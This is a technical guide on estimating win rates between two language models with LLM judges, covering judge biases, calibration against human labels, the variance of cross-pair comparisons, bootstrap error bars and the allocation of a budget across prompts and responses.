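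Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage of position, but the win rate is still pulled toward 50% because some verdicts don't depend on quality. Suppose model A's response is better in 60% of pairs, and the judge picks the first response in 30% of pairs regardless of quality and is right on the rest. If A always comes first, its win rate is 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. With both orders, it is 15% + 0.7 × 60% = 57%, which is still below the correct 60%.

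Verdicts that change with the order of the responses seem to contain almost no information about quality. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with the reference answers in JudgeBench, a test set for judges. When the verdict stayed the same after the responses were swapped, it was right 60 to 69% of the time. When it changed, the first verdict was right 47 to 51% of the time, which is about chance. Recording such pairs as ties therefore loses little information.

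*TrustJudge* adds up the judge's probabilities from the two orders, which can settle conflicting verdicts. Suppose the judge gives A's response a 70% chance of winning, B's 20% and a tie 10% in one order, and 35%, 45% and 20% in the other. The verdicts conflict, but the totals are 105 for A, 65 for B and 30 for a tie, so A wins. With GPT-4o as judge, agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 78.7% to 81.5%.

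With cross-pairs, the evaluator can instead show each pair to the judge once and alternate the order, so that each of A's responses comes first against half of B's. This balances the positions with 32,000 calls instead of 64,000, but the evaluator can no longer tell which verdicts depend on the order.

Reading the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token takes little compute, but it can make position bias look worse than it is. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, reading a verdict from the first token anyway picked whichever response came first.

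### Length, style and repetition

GPT-4 Turbo preferred long responses so strongly that AlpacaEval needed a correction. Newer judges seem to have a weaker preference. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. But a correlation near zero could still result from opposite effects that cancel out. Padding may look thorough or long-winded, so Lukassen and colleagues test it on both the better and the worse of two answers. A judge that rewards padding makes mistakes when the worse answer is padded, and a judge that punishes it makes mistakes when the better one is.

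Style can affect verdicts more than scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of responses from MT-Bench and rewrote the losing one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Averaged over four open-weight judges, the rewriting changed the winner on 35% of pairs when the judges gave verdicts and on 9% when they gave scores.

This favours scoring, but the gap may overstate its advantage. OpenAI's o3-mini, a newer model, did the rewriting and may have improved some responses. Style may also affect scores less partly because scores are less sensitive to differences of any kind. In another test, where both responses followed all the instructions, the judges' scores tied on 85 to 93% of pairs and their verdicts on 2 to 7%. Those ties were correct, but the same insensitivity would hide small real differences.

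A judge seems less likely to choose a response that repeats itself. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) made one answer in each of 500 pairs keep going after it was finished and repeat itself, then asked OpenAI's o3 to choose between the two. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding repetition to the first answer cut its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect.

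Rankings may be less sensitive to these biases than individual verdicts. Remeli and Hardt ranked 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks with known answers, and correcting for length, formatting and a judge's preference for its own model family barely changed the order. They can't say whether this holds for open-ended prompts. Bias also affects a win rate between two models more than a ranking, because it can move the win rate by several points without changing which model is ahead.

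### Telling apart responses to the same prompt

For cross-pairs, the judge has to tell good responses from bad ones within a single prompt. Overall agreement with human ratings is a poor test of this. A response's score can be written as μ + a, where μ is the average score for that prompt and a is how far the response is above or below it. When the evaluator compares it with B's response to the same prompt, μ cancels:

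(μ + a) − (μ + b) = a − b

Suppose a judge gives 9 to every response to an easy prompt and 4 to every response to a hard one. Its scores could agree well with people's ratings over the whole benchmark, but every comparison between the two models' responses to the same prompt would be a tie.

Real judges have a milder version of this problem. In Landesberg's study of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. When the judge was used to pick the best of four responses, it achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have achieved.

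Several samples from one model are even harder to tell apart. Landesberg drew four responses from one Llama model to each of 24 prompts. The judge's overall correlation with a stronger judge was 0.70, but its picks achieved only 2% of the possible improvement. This was a small pilot, but two versions of the same model may produce responses that are just as similar.

Stronger judges do better. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and Llama-3.3-70B had 0.23.

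Sood asked whether differences in score at least predict which response is better. GPT-4.1 nano's scores had a correlation of only 0.390 with reference scores from GPT-5. But when two responses got different scores, the one with the higher score was better 73.6% of the time, according to GPT-5. Sood concludes that such judges are better at comparing responses than at measuring them.

The 73.6% comes from pairing all 480 responses with one another, so nearly all the pairs mix different prompts. Only 49 pairs shared a prompt. The judge tied on 23 of those and was right on 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. Eighteen of those 26 pairs included a model instructed to be unhelpful, and the judge got all 18 right. It was right on only four of the other eight, which were between similar models. Eight pairs are too few to prove anything, but they are the most like a close comparison between two good models.

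### Which method is more accurate

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o was more accurate on RewardBench with verdicts (90.5%) than with scores (88.0%), while smaller judges often did better with scores. They suggest that comparing two responses at once requires a more capable judge.

Remeli and Hardt found that a weak judge could rank models more accurately by comparing pairs of answers than by marking each answer right or wrong. They tested gpt-oss-20b as a judge on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, only about 5% of which it could answer correctly itself. Its ranking put 38% of pairs of models in the wrong order when it marked answers individually and 20% when it compared them. With o3, a much stronger judge on these questions, the two methods did about equally well.

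In Landesberg's results, verdicts were much better than scores at picking the better of two responses. But scores did better when the judge had to compare a prompt's four responses with one another and choose the best. GPT-5 achieved 80% of the possible improvement with scores and 69% with verdicts, on 40 prompts. GPT-4.1 mini achieved 26% with scores and 12% with verdicts, on 100 prompts.

None of these studies measured cross-pair win rates directly, so evaluators have to test the methods on their own prompts. With many responses per prompt, scores are a sensible place to start, averaged over the judge's distribution over scores if possible. If the scores tie on most cross-pairs, or people disagree with them, verdicts on fewer pairs are likely to be a better use of the money.

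### Calibrating against human labels

An evaluator can use a small set of human labels to correct a judge's scores. In the method that Sood describes, people first decide a sample of pairs. The evaluator then fits a curve that turns the difference between two scores, z, into the probability that people prefer the first response:

m(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βz))

Averaging m(z) over the remaining cross-pairs, prompt by prompt, estimates the win rate that people would give. In Sood's data, with GPT-5 standing in for people and scores on a scale from 0 to 1, β was about 4.3. A lead of 0.1 therefore counted as about 0.6 of a win, and a lead of 0.3 as about 0.78. Both responses in each labelled pair should answer the same prompt, because a curve fitted across prompts may be wrong for responses to the same prompt. The error bars also have to include the uncertainty in β.

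This curve can't correct a preference for one model's style. If the judge adds half a point to every response with bullet points, and A uses them more often, the formula doesn't remove A's advantage. Adding length or style to the formula may help, but Landesberg found that adding length made the judges' choices within prompts slightly worse, even though overall agreement improved.

Another option is to train the judge. People often disagree about which response is better, but language models tend to put too much probability on a few answers, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*. They trained judges to match the full distribution of people's labels, not just the most common label. This brought the judges' probabilities closer to the human distribution, which matters if the evaluator uses those probabilities as fractions of a win.

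Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is, because two judges who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a κ of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop, since 85% agreement on two equally common outcomes gives a κ of 0.70. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while κ apparently includes them, so disagreements about ties probably explain much of the remaining drop.

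### The judge's randomness and its bias

Repeated verdicts on one pair reduce only the judge's own randomness, and they use up calls that could go to new pairs. For example, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests its training method on FictionBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Each model writes two responses to each of 20 prompts, which makes 40 pairs, and GPT-5.2 judges each pair seven times, for 280 verdicts.

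Suppose the true win rate is 60%, there are no ties and the pairs are independent. Judging 40 pairs seven times each would leave a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, even if the repeats made the judge perfectly consistent. With 280 different pairs judged once each, it would be about three points. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* likewise recommends collecting new responses before repeating judgments, because the variance from its models' responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from its judges.

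Repeats are more useful when the verdict on a particular pair matters. Yagubyan found that, on average, it took 11 repeats for the majority verdict to have a 95% probability of matching the majority of 50. For a win rate, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine the repeats. If the judge prefers A's response 70% of the time, averaging gives A 0.7 of a win and a majority vote gives it a full win. A majority vote therefore changes what the win rate measures, while averaging only reduces noise, because a single verdict already has an expected value of 0.7.

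Repeating judgments or sampling more responses doesn't remove a judge's bias. If two models are equally good but the judge's preference for A's formatting gives A 55% of wins, sampling more responses will only produce a more precise estimate of that 55%. Consistent judges can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their verdicts but were also the most biased by position.

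If one judge scores both models, its strictness largely cancels out, but its disagreements with other judges about particular responses do not. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) had several judges rate the safety of four models' responses. About 44% of the variance in the ratings came from some judges being stricter than others, and another 17% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses.

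### Checks before trusting a judge

The evaluator should settle the judge's instructions first, because small changes can matter. When Yagubyan tried two equivalent wordings, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. These checks can then run on a sample of the real responses:

1. Ask people to decide about 200 cross-pairs, each from a different prompt, without telling them which model wrote what. Compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. If the judge agrees about 75% of the time, the standard error is about three points. Obviously bad responses should not be added to the sample, since they make any judge look good.
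2. For a pairwise judge, show it pairs in which both responses come from the same model. If one position wins clearly more than half the time, the judge has a position bias.
3. Ask the judge about the same pairs again, in the same order, and count how many verdicts change.
4. Pad some responses, change their formatting or make them repeat themselves, and count the changed verdicts again. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the changes that occur when the judge simply sees the same pair twice. If padding changes 12% of verdicts and asking again changes 5%, the effect of padding is about 7 percentage points.
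5. For a pointwise judge, get pairwise verdicts on one random cross-pair per prompt. With 500 prompts and both orders, this adds 1,000 calls to the 8,000. If the two win rates differ by much more than their error bars allow, use the human labels to decide which method to trust.
6. Repeat the comparison with a judge from another developer, preferably one that made neither model. If the two judges name different winners, sampling more responses won't settle the matter, and the evaluator needs more human labels.

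## How many samples and prompts, and what error bars

Comparing each of model A's eight responses to a prompt with each of model B's eight gives 64 results, but they come from only 16 responses. If one of A's responses is very bad, it loses all eight of its comparisons. Treating the 64 results as independent trials therefore makes the error bars far too narrow.

### The variance of a cross-pair win rate

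Brunner and Konietschke (2024), in *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance*, give the exact variance of a win rate that counts ties as half a win. For one prompt with N responses from each model, it is:

variance = [ (N − 1)(u + v) + p(1 − p) − t/4 ] / N²

Here p is A's win probability on the prompt and t is the probability of a tie. Each of A's responses has its own chance of beating a random response from B, and u is the variance of that chance across A's responses. v is the same quantity for B's responses.

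The formula comes from considering the cross-pairs two at a time. If two cross-pairs have no response in common, their results are independent. Their results have covariance u if they share one of A's responses and v if they share one of B's. Each cross-pair shares A's response with N − 1 others and B's response with another N − 1, which explains the first term. The remainder, p(1 − p) − t/4, is the variance of a single comparison. The formula assumes independent draws, so it fails if the two models share random seeds.

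The simplest case is two identical models that never tie. A response's chance of beating a random one is then its percentile, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Such a quantity has a variance of 1/12, so u and v are both 1/12, and p(1 − p) is 1/4:

variance = [ (N − 1)/6 + 1/4 ] / N² = (2N + 1) / (12N²)

Matched pairs share no responses, so the variance of their win rate is 1/(4N). With eight responses per model, that is 0.031, compared with 0.022 for all 64 cross-pairs. The ratio of the cross-pair variance to the matched-pair variance is 2/3 + 1/(3N), so in this case using all cross-pairs never removes more than a third of the variance.

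| Design on one prompt | Responses per model | Comparisons | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 8 | 8 | 0.0313 | 17.7 points |
| Each response meets two opponents | 8 | 16 | 0.0260 | 16.1 points |
| All cross-pairs | 8 | 64 | 0.0221 | 14.9 points |
| More matched pairs | 12 | 12 | 0.0208 | 14.4 points |
| Fresh responses for every comparison | 64 | 64 | 0.0039 | 6.3 points |

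The 64 cross-pairs give about as much information as 11 independent comparisons. Even when every response from one model is compared with every response from the other, an evaluator needs about 17 responses per model to reduce the standard error on one prompt's win rate to 10 percentage points, and about 67 to reduce it to 5.

Ties reduce the benefit of crossing. If responses are scored only as right or wrong, crossing has no benefit, because the win rate depends only on the two models' accuracies. With three equally common scores, crossing removes at most 11% of the variance, and with five, at most 20%. Crossing therefore helps much less when the judge gives most responses the same score.

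An inconsistent pairwise judge instead increases the benefit of crossing, because crossing also averages out the judge's randomness. If the judge effectively picks a winner at random on 30% of comparisons, the variance for eight responses is still 0.031 with matched pairs but 0.013 with full crossing, which is 59% lower.

The two models should normally have equal numbers of responses. *Sample size determination for win statistics in cluster-randomized trials* (2025) proves the equivalent result for patients in two treatment groups. *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (2017) gives the effective sample size for n₁ and n₂ responses as n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), which is 4 for eight responses each but 3 for a split of twelve and four. If one model has only one stored response, the effective sample size stays below 1 however many responses the other has. For two identical models, the standard error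 of the win rate on that prompt would then never fall below about 29 points.

### When crossing is worth the cost

With a pointwise judge, crossing is free once every response has a score, so there is no reason to use matched pairs.

With a pairwise judge, crossing eight responses from each model takes 64 verdicts per prompt, while matching them takes eight. Twelve matched pairs give a slightly more precise estimate than the full crossing, and they need eight more responses but 52 fewer verdicts. Crossing is therefore cheaper only if a response costs more than about 6.5 times as much as a verdict. That could be true for an AI agent that works for an hour on each task, but rarely for ordinary chat replies.

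Crossing is even harder to justify with human judges because they cost more. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts a human judgment at $5 and a language model's at one cent or less. Crossing eight responses per model on 500 prompts takes 32,000 judgments, which would cost at most $320 with a language model and $160,000 with people.

Partial crossing is a reasonable compromise. The evaluator compares A's first response with B's first and second, A's second with B's second and third, and so on, ending with A's last against B's last and first. With eight responses from each model, this takes only 16 verdicts and achieves 57% of the variance reduction of full crossing.

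### When more responses stop helping

All these figures describe a single prompt. Over a whole test set, the choice of prompts adds between-prompt noise, which more responses cannot reduce. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, derive the total variance for accuracy. The same formula holds for matched pairs without ties:

variance = σ²/M + (w − w² − σ²)/(MN)

Here w is the overall win rate, M is the number of prompts, and σ is the standard deviation of the win probabilities across prompts. The first term is the between-prompt noise, which doesn't contain N, and the second is the within-prompt noise.

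If A wins 60% of comparisons over 100 prompts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Matched pairs per prompt | Win probabilities vary by 20 points (σ = 0.2) | By 40 points (σ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| No limit | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In the first case, going from one pair of responses per prompt to eight halves the standard error, and going from eight to fifty lowers it by less than half a point. With eight responses per model, comparing every response from one model with every response from the other would lower the standard error from 2.5 points to about 2.4. In the second case, extra responses hardly help. Using 800 prompts once each would give a standard error of 1.7 points in both cases.

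### How large the two kinds of noise are

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, December 2025, revised 2026) has the most extensive measurements, covering more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. Wang calls within-prompt noise "prediction noise" and between-prompt noise "data noise".

Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in question-by-question comparisons of two models. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the data was typically less than half the standard error from the predictions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total noise hardly changed.

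Wang works through an example with the 164 problems of HumanEval and two models that each solve about half of them. "Paired" here means comparing the models on the same problem, and "averaged" means sampling many answers per problem:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
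| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing results by prompt removes the noise from differences in prompt difficulty that affect both models, and averaging over many responses per prompt removes most of the noise from random sampling. Either step alone reduces the total noise only a little, because the other source remains.

Averaging can help even more when the models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. With one answer per problem, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold for significance. Averaging over five successive versions from each run raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

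Wang notes that all this evidence concerns accuracy and may not hold for other kinds of evaluation, but the arithmetic does carry over to win rates. A cross-pair win rate is already paired, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Pairing matters a great deal with judges' scores. In Landesberg's study of 5,000 chatbot prompts, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts, and pairing cancels out whatever part of that affects both models equally. The scale also changes, because with half credit for ties, an accuracy difference of 2 to 4 points is a win rate of only 51% to 52%.

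The balance between prompt noise and response noise may differ from one setting to another. Zhu and colleagues measured both in judges' scores of single models. On MT-Bench, the variance from the prompts was about four to eight times the variance from the responses for the three models with a measurable response effect. On MindEval, which simulates therapy sessions, the responses contributed more than the prompts for the same three models. Comparing two models would cancel some of the prompt variance, so these ratios don't apply directly to win rates. Longjohn and colleagues' win probabilities, which are more direct evidence, varied widely from prompt to prompt.

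Even on one benchmark, how much repeated sampling helps depends on what the evaluator compares. Researchers at the job site Indeed ran five small models on multiple-choice questions, five times with instructions to reason step by step and five times without. They estimated ρ, the share of the variance in the score difference that came from variation between questions. On mathematics, ρ was 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B, which gained 42 points from reasoning step by step, and using five runs instead of one narrowed the error bar by only 3%. For Qwen 3 8B, which lost one point, ρ was 0.02 and the error bar shrank by 54%. A developer comparing two versions of one model is probably closer to the Qwen case.

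The same pattern appears in the results of Zhang and colleagues, who drew 50 responses per prompt from four open-weight models on four benchmarks. Drawing 50 responses instead of one cut the standard error of a model's accuracy by 9% to 50%. The smallest reduction was for Llama 3.1 70B on 12,187 exam questions, where the standard error fell from 0.44 to 0.40 points. Using 21% more questions would have had the same effect. The largest was for Ministral 8B on 756 reasoning problems, where it fell from 1.82 to 0.91 points. Matching that with one response per problem would have taken four times as many problems.

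### Error bars from whole prompts

The prompts are the independent units in the data, so the error bars should come from the variation between them. One general method is the bootstrap, which simulates new test sets by drawing repeatedly from the existing one:

1. For each prompt, average the N × N results to get one win rate.
2. Draw M prompts at random from the M in the test set, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each one brings all its responses from both models.
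3. Average the win rates of the prompts drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 5,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of a 95% interval.

Each prompt's win rate already contains its own sampling error, so the variation between prompts reflects both within-prompt and between-prompt noise, and the within-prompt part doesn't need to be added separately.

Indeed tested this method and several alternatives on simulated data with 200 prompts, five runs per prompt and a true accuracy of 70%. A good 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of simulations and be as narrow as possible:

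| What the bootstrap draws | Intervals containing the true value | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Prompts, then five runs from each with replacement | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Prompts, then one run from each | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Prompts, with the majority answer of the five runs | 0% | 8.9 points |

Resampling both prompts and runs to compute the error bar counts the within-prompt noise roughly twice. Drawing only one run per prompt gives the uncertainty of a single run, which is too wide for an estimate that averages five. Using the majority answer changes what is measured. With three runs and two possible answers, a model that is right 70% of the time has a correct majority 78% of the time. For the same reason, an evaluator should not reduce each prompt to a single winner before computing the error bar.

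For a plain average, a formula works just as well:

95% interval = Ŵ ± 1.96 · s/√M

Here s is the standard deviation of the prompt-level win rates. In the simulation, this formula gave almost exactly the same width and accuracy as the bootstrap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, prefers such formulas and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in simple cases. The bootstrap is more convenient for measures such as the win ratio, whose formula is more complicated.

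Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used the bootstrap to compare training methods meant to make a small reasoning model safer. They sampled eight responses to each of 200 prompts from every version of the model. When they redrew the prompts, they kept every version's responses to a prompt together. One method, ESPG, cut the rate of unsafe responses by 5.5 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 7.6. Another, GRPO, cut it by only 0.2 points, with an interval from a cut of 1.9 to a rise of 1.6.

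Earlier tests, with one greedy response per prompt, gave contradictory results for GRPO. It appeared to raise the unsafe rate by 3 points in one run and lower it by 5.5 in the other. Judging the second run's responses five more times still showed a drop of 4.5 points, so the judge's inconsistency was not the main cause. Sampling new responses showed that the apparent improvement was noise.

### What happens if every pair counts as a trial

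Suppose an evaluator draws eight responses per model on each of 100 prompts and treats the 6,400 cross-pairs as independent. At a win rate of 60%, the evaluator would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points. The true standard error is about 2.4 points if win probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, and about 4.1 points if that standard deviation is 40.

The calculation is wrong even if the prompts make no difference. Two identical models would appear significantly different about 41% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. If the prompts vary by 20 points, that rate rises to about 60%.

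Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of results per prompt and ρ is their correlation within a prompt. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent results. The formula assumes that all results on a prompt are equally correlated. This isn't true of cross-pairs, because some pairs share a response and others don't, so the bootstrap is safer for them.

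The mistake is easy to make with ordinary repeated responses too. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, initially treated 8,830 responses to 350 prompts as independent. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, which gave a design effect of 5.15. The sample was therefore equivalent to only about 1,716 independent responses, and the intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects were large enough that they still held after the correction. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of simulated mental-health patients, avoided the problem by averaging the 30 responses in each group before analyzing them. Treating all 28,800 responses as independent would have made its standard errors four to seven times too small.

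### Cases where the usual error bars fail

Error bars are less reliable with few prompts. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), bootstraps over few groups underestimate the noise, and earlier research found normal intervals unreliable for a few hundred items or fewer. For a simple average over 20 prompts, a bootstrap interval is about 9% too narrow. The problem is worse when the result is extreme. If A wins every comparison on all 20 prompts, the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%, but A would still get this result about one time in twenty if it lost on 14% of all such prompts.

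When several prompts share a source, such as ten questions about the same document, the evaluator should resample whole documents with all their questions, because a model that misreads a document may get all ten wrong.

If the prompts in the test are the only ones that matter, the error bar should leave out between-prompt noise. The evaluator then needs an estimate of the within-prompt variance, and the formula from Brunner and Konietschke provides an unbiased one:

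variance = [ (Q₁ + Q₂)/N² − p(1 − p) + t/4 ] / (N − 1)²

Each of A's responses gets one point for every B response it beats and half a point for every tie. Q₁ is the sum of the squared differences between these scores and their average. Q₂ is computed the same way for B's responses, and p and t are now the observed win rate and share of ties.

In the earlier example, A's responses scored 8, 7, 7 and 3, and B's scored 7, 7, 6 and 5. A's counts are 4, 3, 3 and 0, so Q₁ is 9. B's are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so Q₂ is 1. The variance is (10/16 − 0.234 + 0.063)/9, or about 0.05, so A's win rate of 62.5% on this prompt has a standard error of 22 points. The evaluator gets the standard error of the overall win rate on a fixed set of prompts by averaging these variances over the prompts, dividing by M and taking the square root.

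The same estimate helps separate the two kinds of noise. The variance of the prompt-level win rates includes sampling error, which makes it too large to use as σ², so the evaluator should subtract the average within-prompt variance. Wang found that skipping the equivalent correction on MATH500, with five answers per question, caused an error of about 70% that adding more questions did not fix.

None of these methods detects a fault that affects a whole run, such as a broken formatting step or a server problem. Zhang and colleagues report an 18.6-point gap between the best and worst runs of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Given their standard errors, 50 runs should have spanned only about three points, as those of Qwen 2.5 7B and Ministral 8B did. Something other than independent sampling probably affected some of the Llama runs. Comparing the totals of separate runs is a simple way to catch such faults.

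### Dividing a budget

A standard planning formula gives the number of prompts needed for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference:

M = 10.5 × (σ² + within-prompt variance) / (win rate − 0.5)²

To detect a 55% win rate with one response per model on each prompt, an evaluator needs about 1,050 prompts. With eight matched pairs of responses per prompt, the number falls to about 280 if the win probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, but only to about 720 if the standard deviation is 40 points.

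The best number of responses also depends on how much a new prompt costs. If writing a prompt costs C, and generating and judging one matched pair costs c, the cheapest way to reach a given standard error is:

N = √[ (C/c) × (average within-prompt variance of one pair / σ²) ]

In the 60% example with σ = 0.2, this variance ratio is 5. If a prompt costs 50 cents and a pair of responses costs 10 cents, the best N is 5. If an expert charges $20 for each prompt, the best N rises to about 32. With σ = 0.4, the best N is about 2 for the 50-cent prompts and 10 for the $20 prompts. If prompts are free and plentiful, one response per prompt from each model is best for estimating the overall win rate.

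The evaluator has to estimate σ from a pilot. Indeed recommends starting with three to five runs per prompt, then deciding whether more would help. But pilots are often too small to estimate σ accurately, so allowing some margin is wise. Medical researchers have found the same problem when planning trials on groups of patients.

Repeating the judge's verdicts should be the last priority. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran the same judge ten times on responses from ten models. About 5% of individual verdicts flipped between runs on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but no model switched between beating and losing to the baseline overall. The remaining uncertainty about closely ranked models came mainly from the limited number of prompts.

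If several judges are available, Zhu and colleagues recommend giving each new response to the next judge in turn, instead of having every judge score every response. At five judge calls per prompt on MT-Bench, this reduced the variance by about 27 to 40% compared with picking a judge at random each time. For cross-pairs, however, one judge should score all the responses to a prompt, and the next judge should take the next prompt. Otherwise, a response could win only because its judge was more lenient.

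### Choosing prompts as the results come in

An evaluator can also save money by stopping as soon as the winner is clear. The usual 95% interval isn't valid for this, because checking it after every comparison gives the evaluator many chances to see a false difference.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (November 2026) use a method that lets evaluators stop the comparison at any time. Each model has a running total that starts at 1. With an expected win rate of 60% and randomly drawn prompts, each win multiplies a model's total by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. The first model whose total reaches 20 is the winner. If a model is not better, its total does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty.

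If the true win rate is 60%, this takes about 150 comparisons on average. Lee's rule for a fixed number of comparisons requires 263 to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

The method also chooses which prompts to use, favouring those on which the model currently ahead is likely to win. To find them, a language model reads the prompts and the results so far and predicts which of the two models people will prefer on each prompt. To keep the test fair, the method multiplies each update by the prompt's intended share of the sample divided by its probability of being drawn.

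Choosing prompts instead of drawing them at random helped only modestly, requiring fewer judgments in 57%, 57% and 59% of trials on three collections of preference data. Choosing the prompts with the most uncertain outcomes did worse than random on all three, probably because a prompt on which each model wins about half the time gives little information about which is better overall. Longjohn and colleagues did benefit from sampling borderline prompts, but they wanted to count the prompts above a threshold.

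The full system, which also selects which models to compare, ranked up to 46 models using about 7 to 22% of the available judgments. Since the choice of prompts made little difference, most of the reduction probably came from stopping early and comparing fewer pairs of models.

This approach suits an evaluator who only needs to know which model is better. It works less well for estimating a win rate, because comparisons that stop when one model is far enough ahead tend to exaggerate its lead. An evaluator who wants to report a win rate with an ordinary error bar should fix the prompts and the number of responses before starting.

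## What a win rate hides: margins and rare failures

A win rate depends on which response in each pair is better, but not on how much better it is. In the earlier example, model A's four responses to a prompt score 8, 8, 8 and 0, and model B's all score 7. A wins 75% of the cross-pairs, although its mean score is 6 and B's is 7. If A's bad response scored 6 instead of 0, A's mean would rise to 7.5, above B's, but A's win rate would still be 75%.

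### Win rate or mean score

The mean is the right summary when the scores measure something that adds up over many uses, such as minutes saved. If each point were a minute saved, a company that sent 1,000 requests like this one to A instead of B would save about 1,000 fewer minutes. The win rate measures how likely a person who gets one response from each model is to find A's better. If responses that score below some minimum do harm, the evaluator should also report how often each model falls below it. With a minimum of 4, A falls below it 25% of the time and B never does.

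A mean also depends on the size of the steps in the scale. Suppose A scores 8 on three responses out of four and 0 on the other, while B always scores 7. B has the higher mean only because the drop from 7 to 0 counts for more than three times as much as the step from 7 to 8. If a language model chose the scores, that ratio may be arbitrary. Changing the 0 to a 5 would put A ahead, by 7.25 to 7.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply this argument to reward models. Reward models are trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, so there may be no true numerical score to learn, only an order. The two therefore consider the win rate a more natural measure than average reward for open-ended work. But they also prove that a reward model can agree closely with the true order on pairs and still lead to choices that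 are poor when measured by average true reward, so meaningful scores are worth keeping when they exist.

The scale of a reward model can also change from prompt to prompt. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between a response's score and rank varied with the prompt. An average of raw scores gives more influence to prompts with widely spread scores, whereas a win rate weights every prompt equally.

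### Comparing whole distributions

Economists can compare two sets of outcomes without reducing each to one number by checking for first-order stochastic dominance. A dominates B if, for every possible score, A is at least as likely as B to reach it. With equal numbers of responses, an evaluator can check this by sorting both lists of scores and comparing them position by position. Scores of 9, 8, 6 and 4 dominate scores of 8, 7, 6 and 3. In the example at the start of this section, neither model dominates, because A is more likely to reach 8 and B is more likely to reach 7.

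First-order dominance uses only the order of the scores, so everyone who prefers higher scores should prefer the dominant model, however much they value each step. Second-order dominance is a weaker condition that takes risk into account. B has it over A if the average of B's worst responses is at least as high as the average of A's, whatever share of the responses counts as the worst:

| Responses included | A's average | B's average |
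|---|---|---|
| Worst quarter | 0 | 7 |
| Worst half | 4 | 7 |
| Worst three quarters | 5.3 | 7 |
| All | 6 | 7 |

B is ahead in every row, so it has second-order dominance over A despite losing 75% of the cross-pairs. Anyone who dislikes risk, meaning that each extra point is worth no more to them than the one before, should prefer B. This comparison uses averages, so it again needs a scale with meaningful steps.

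### What dominance implies about the win rate

If A has first-order dominance over B on a prompt, its half-credit win rate there is at least 50%. This is because two models with the same score distribution each have a win rate of exactly 50%, and raising some of A's scores can only turn losses into ties or wins. *A contamination model for approximate stochastic order* (2014) adds that the win rate is above 50% unless the two distributions are identical.

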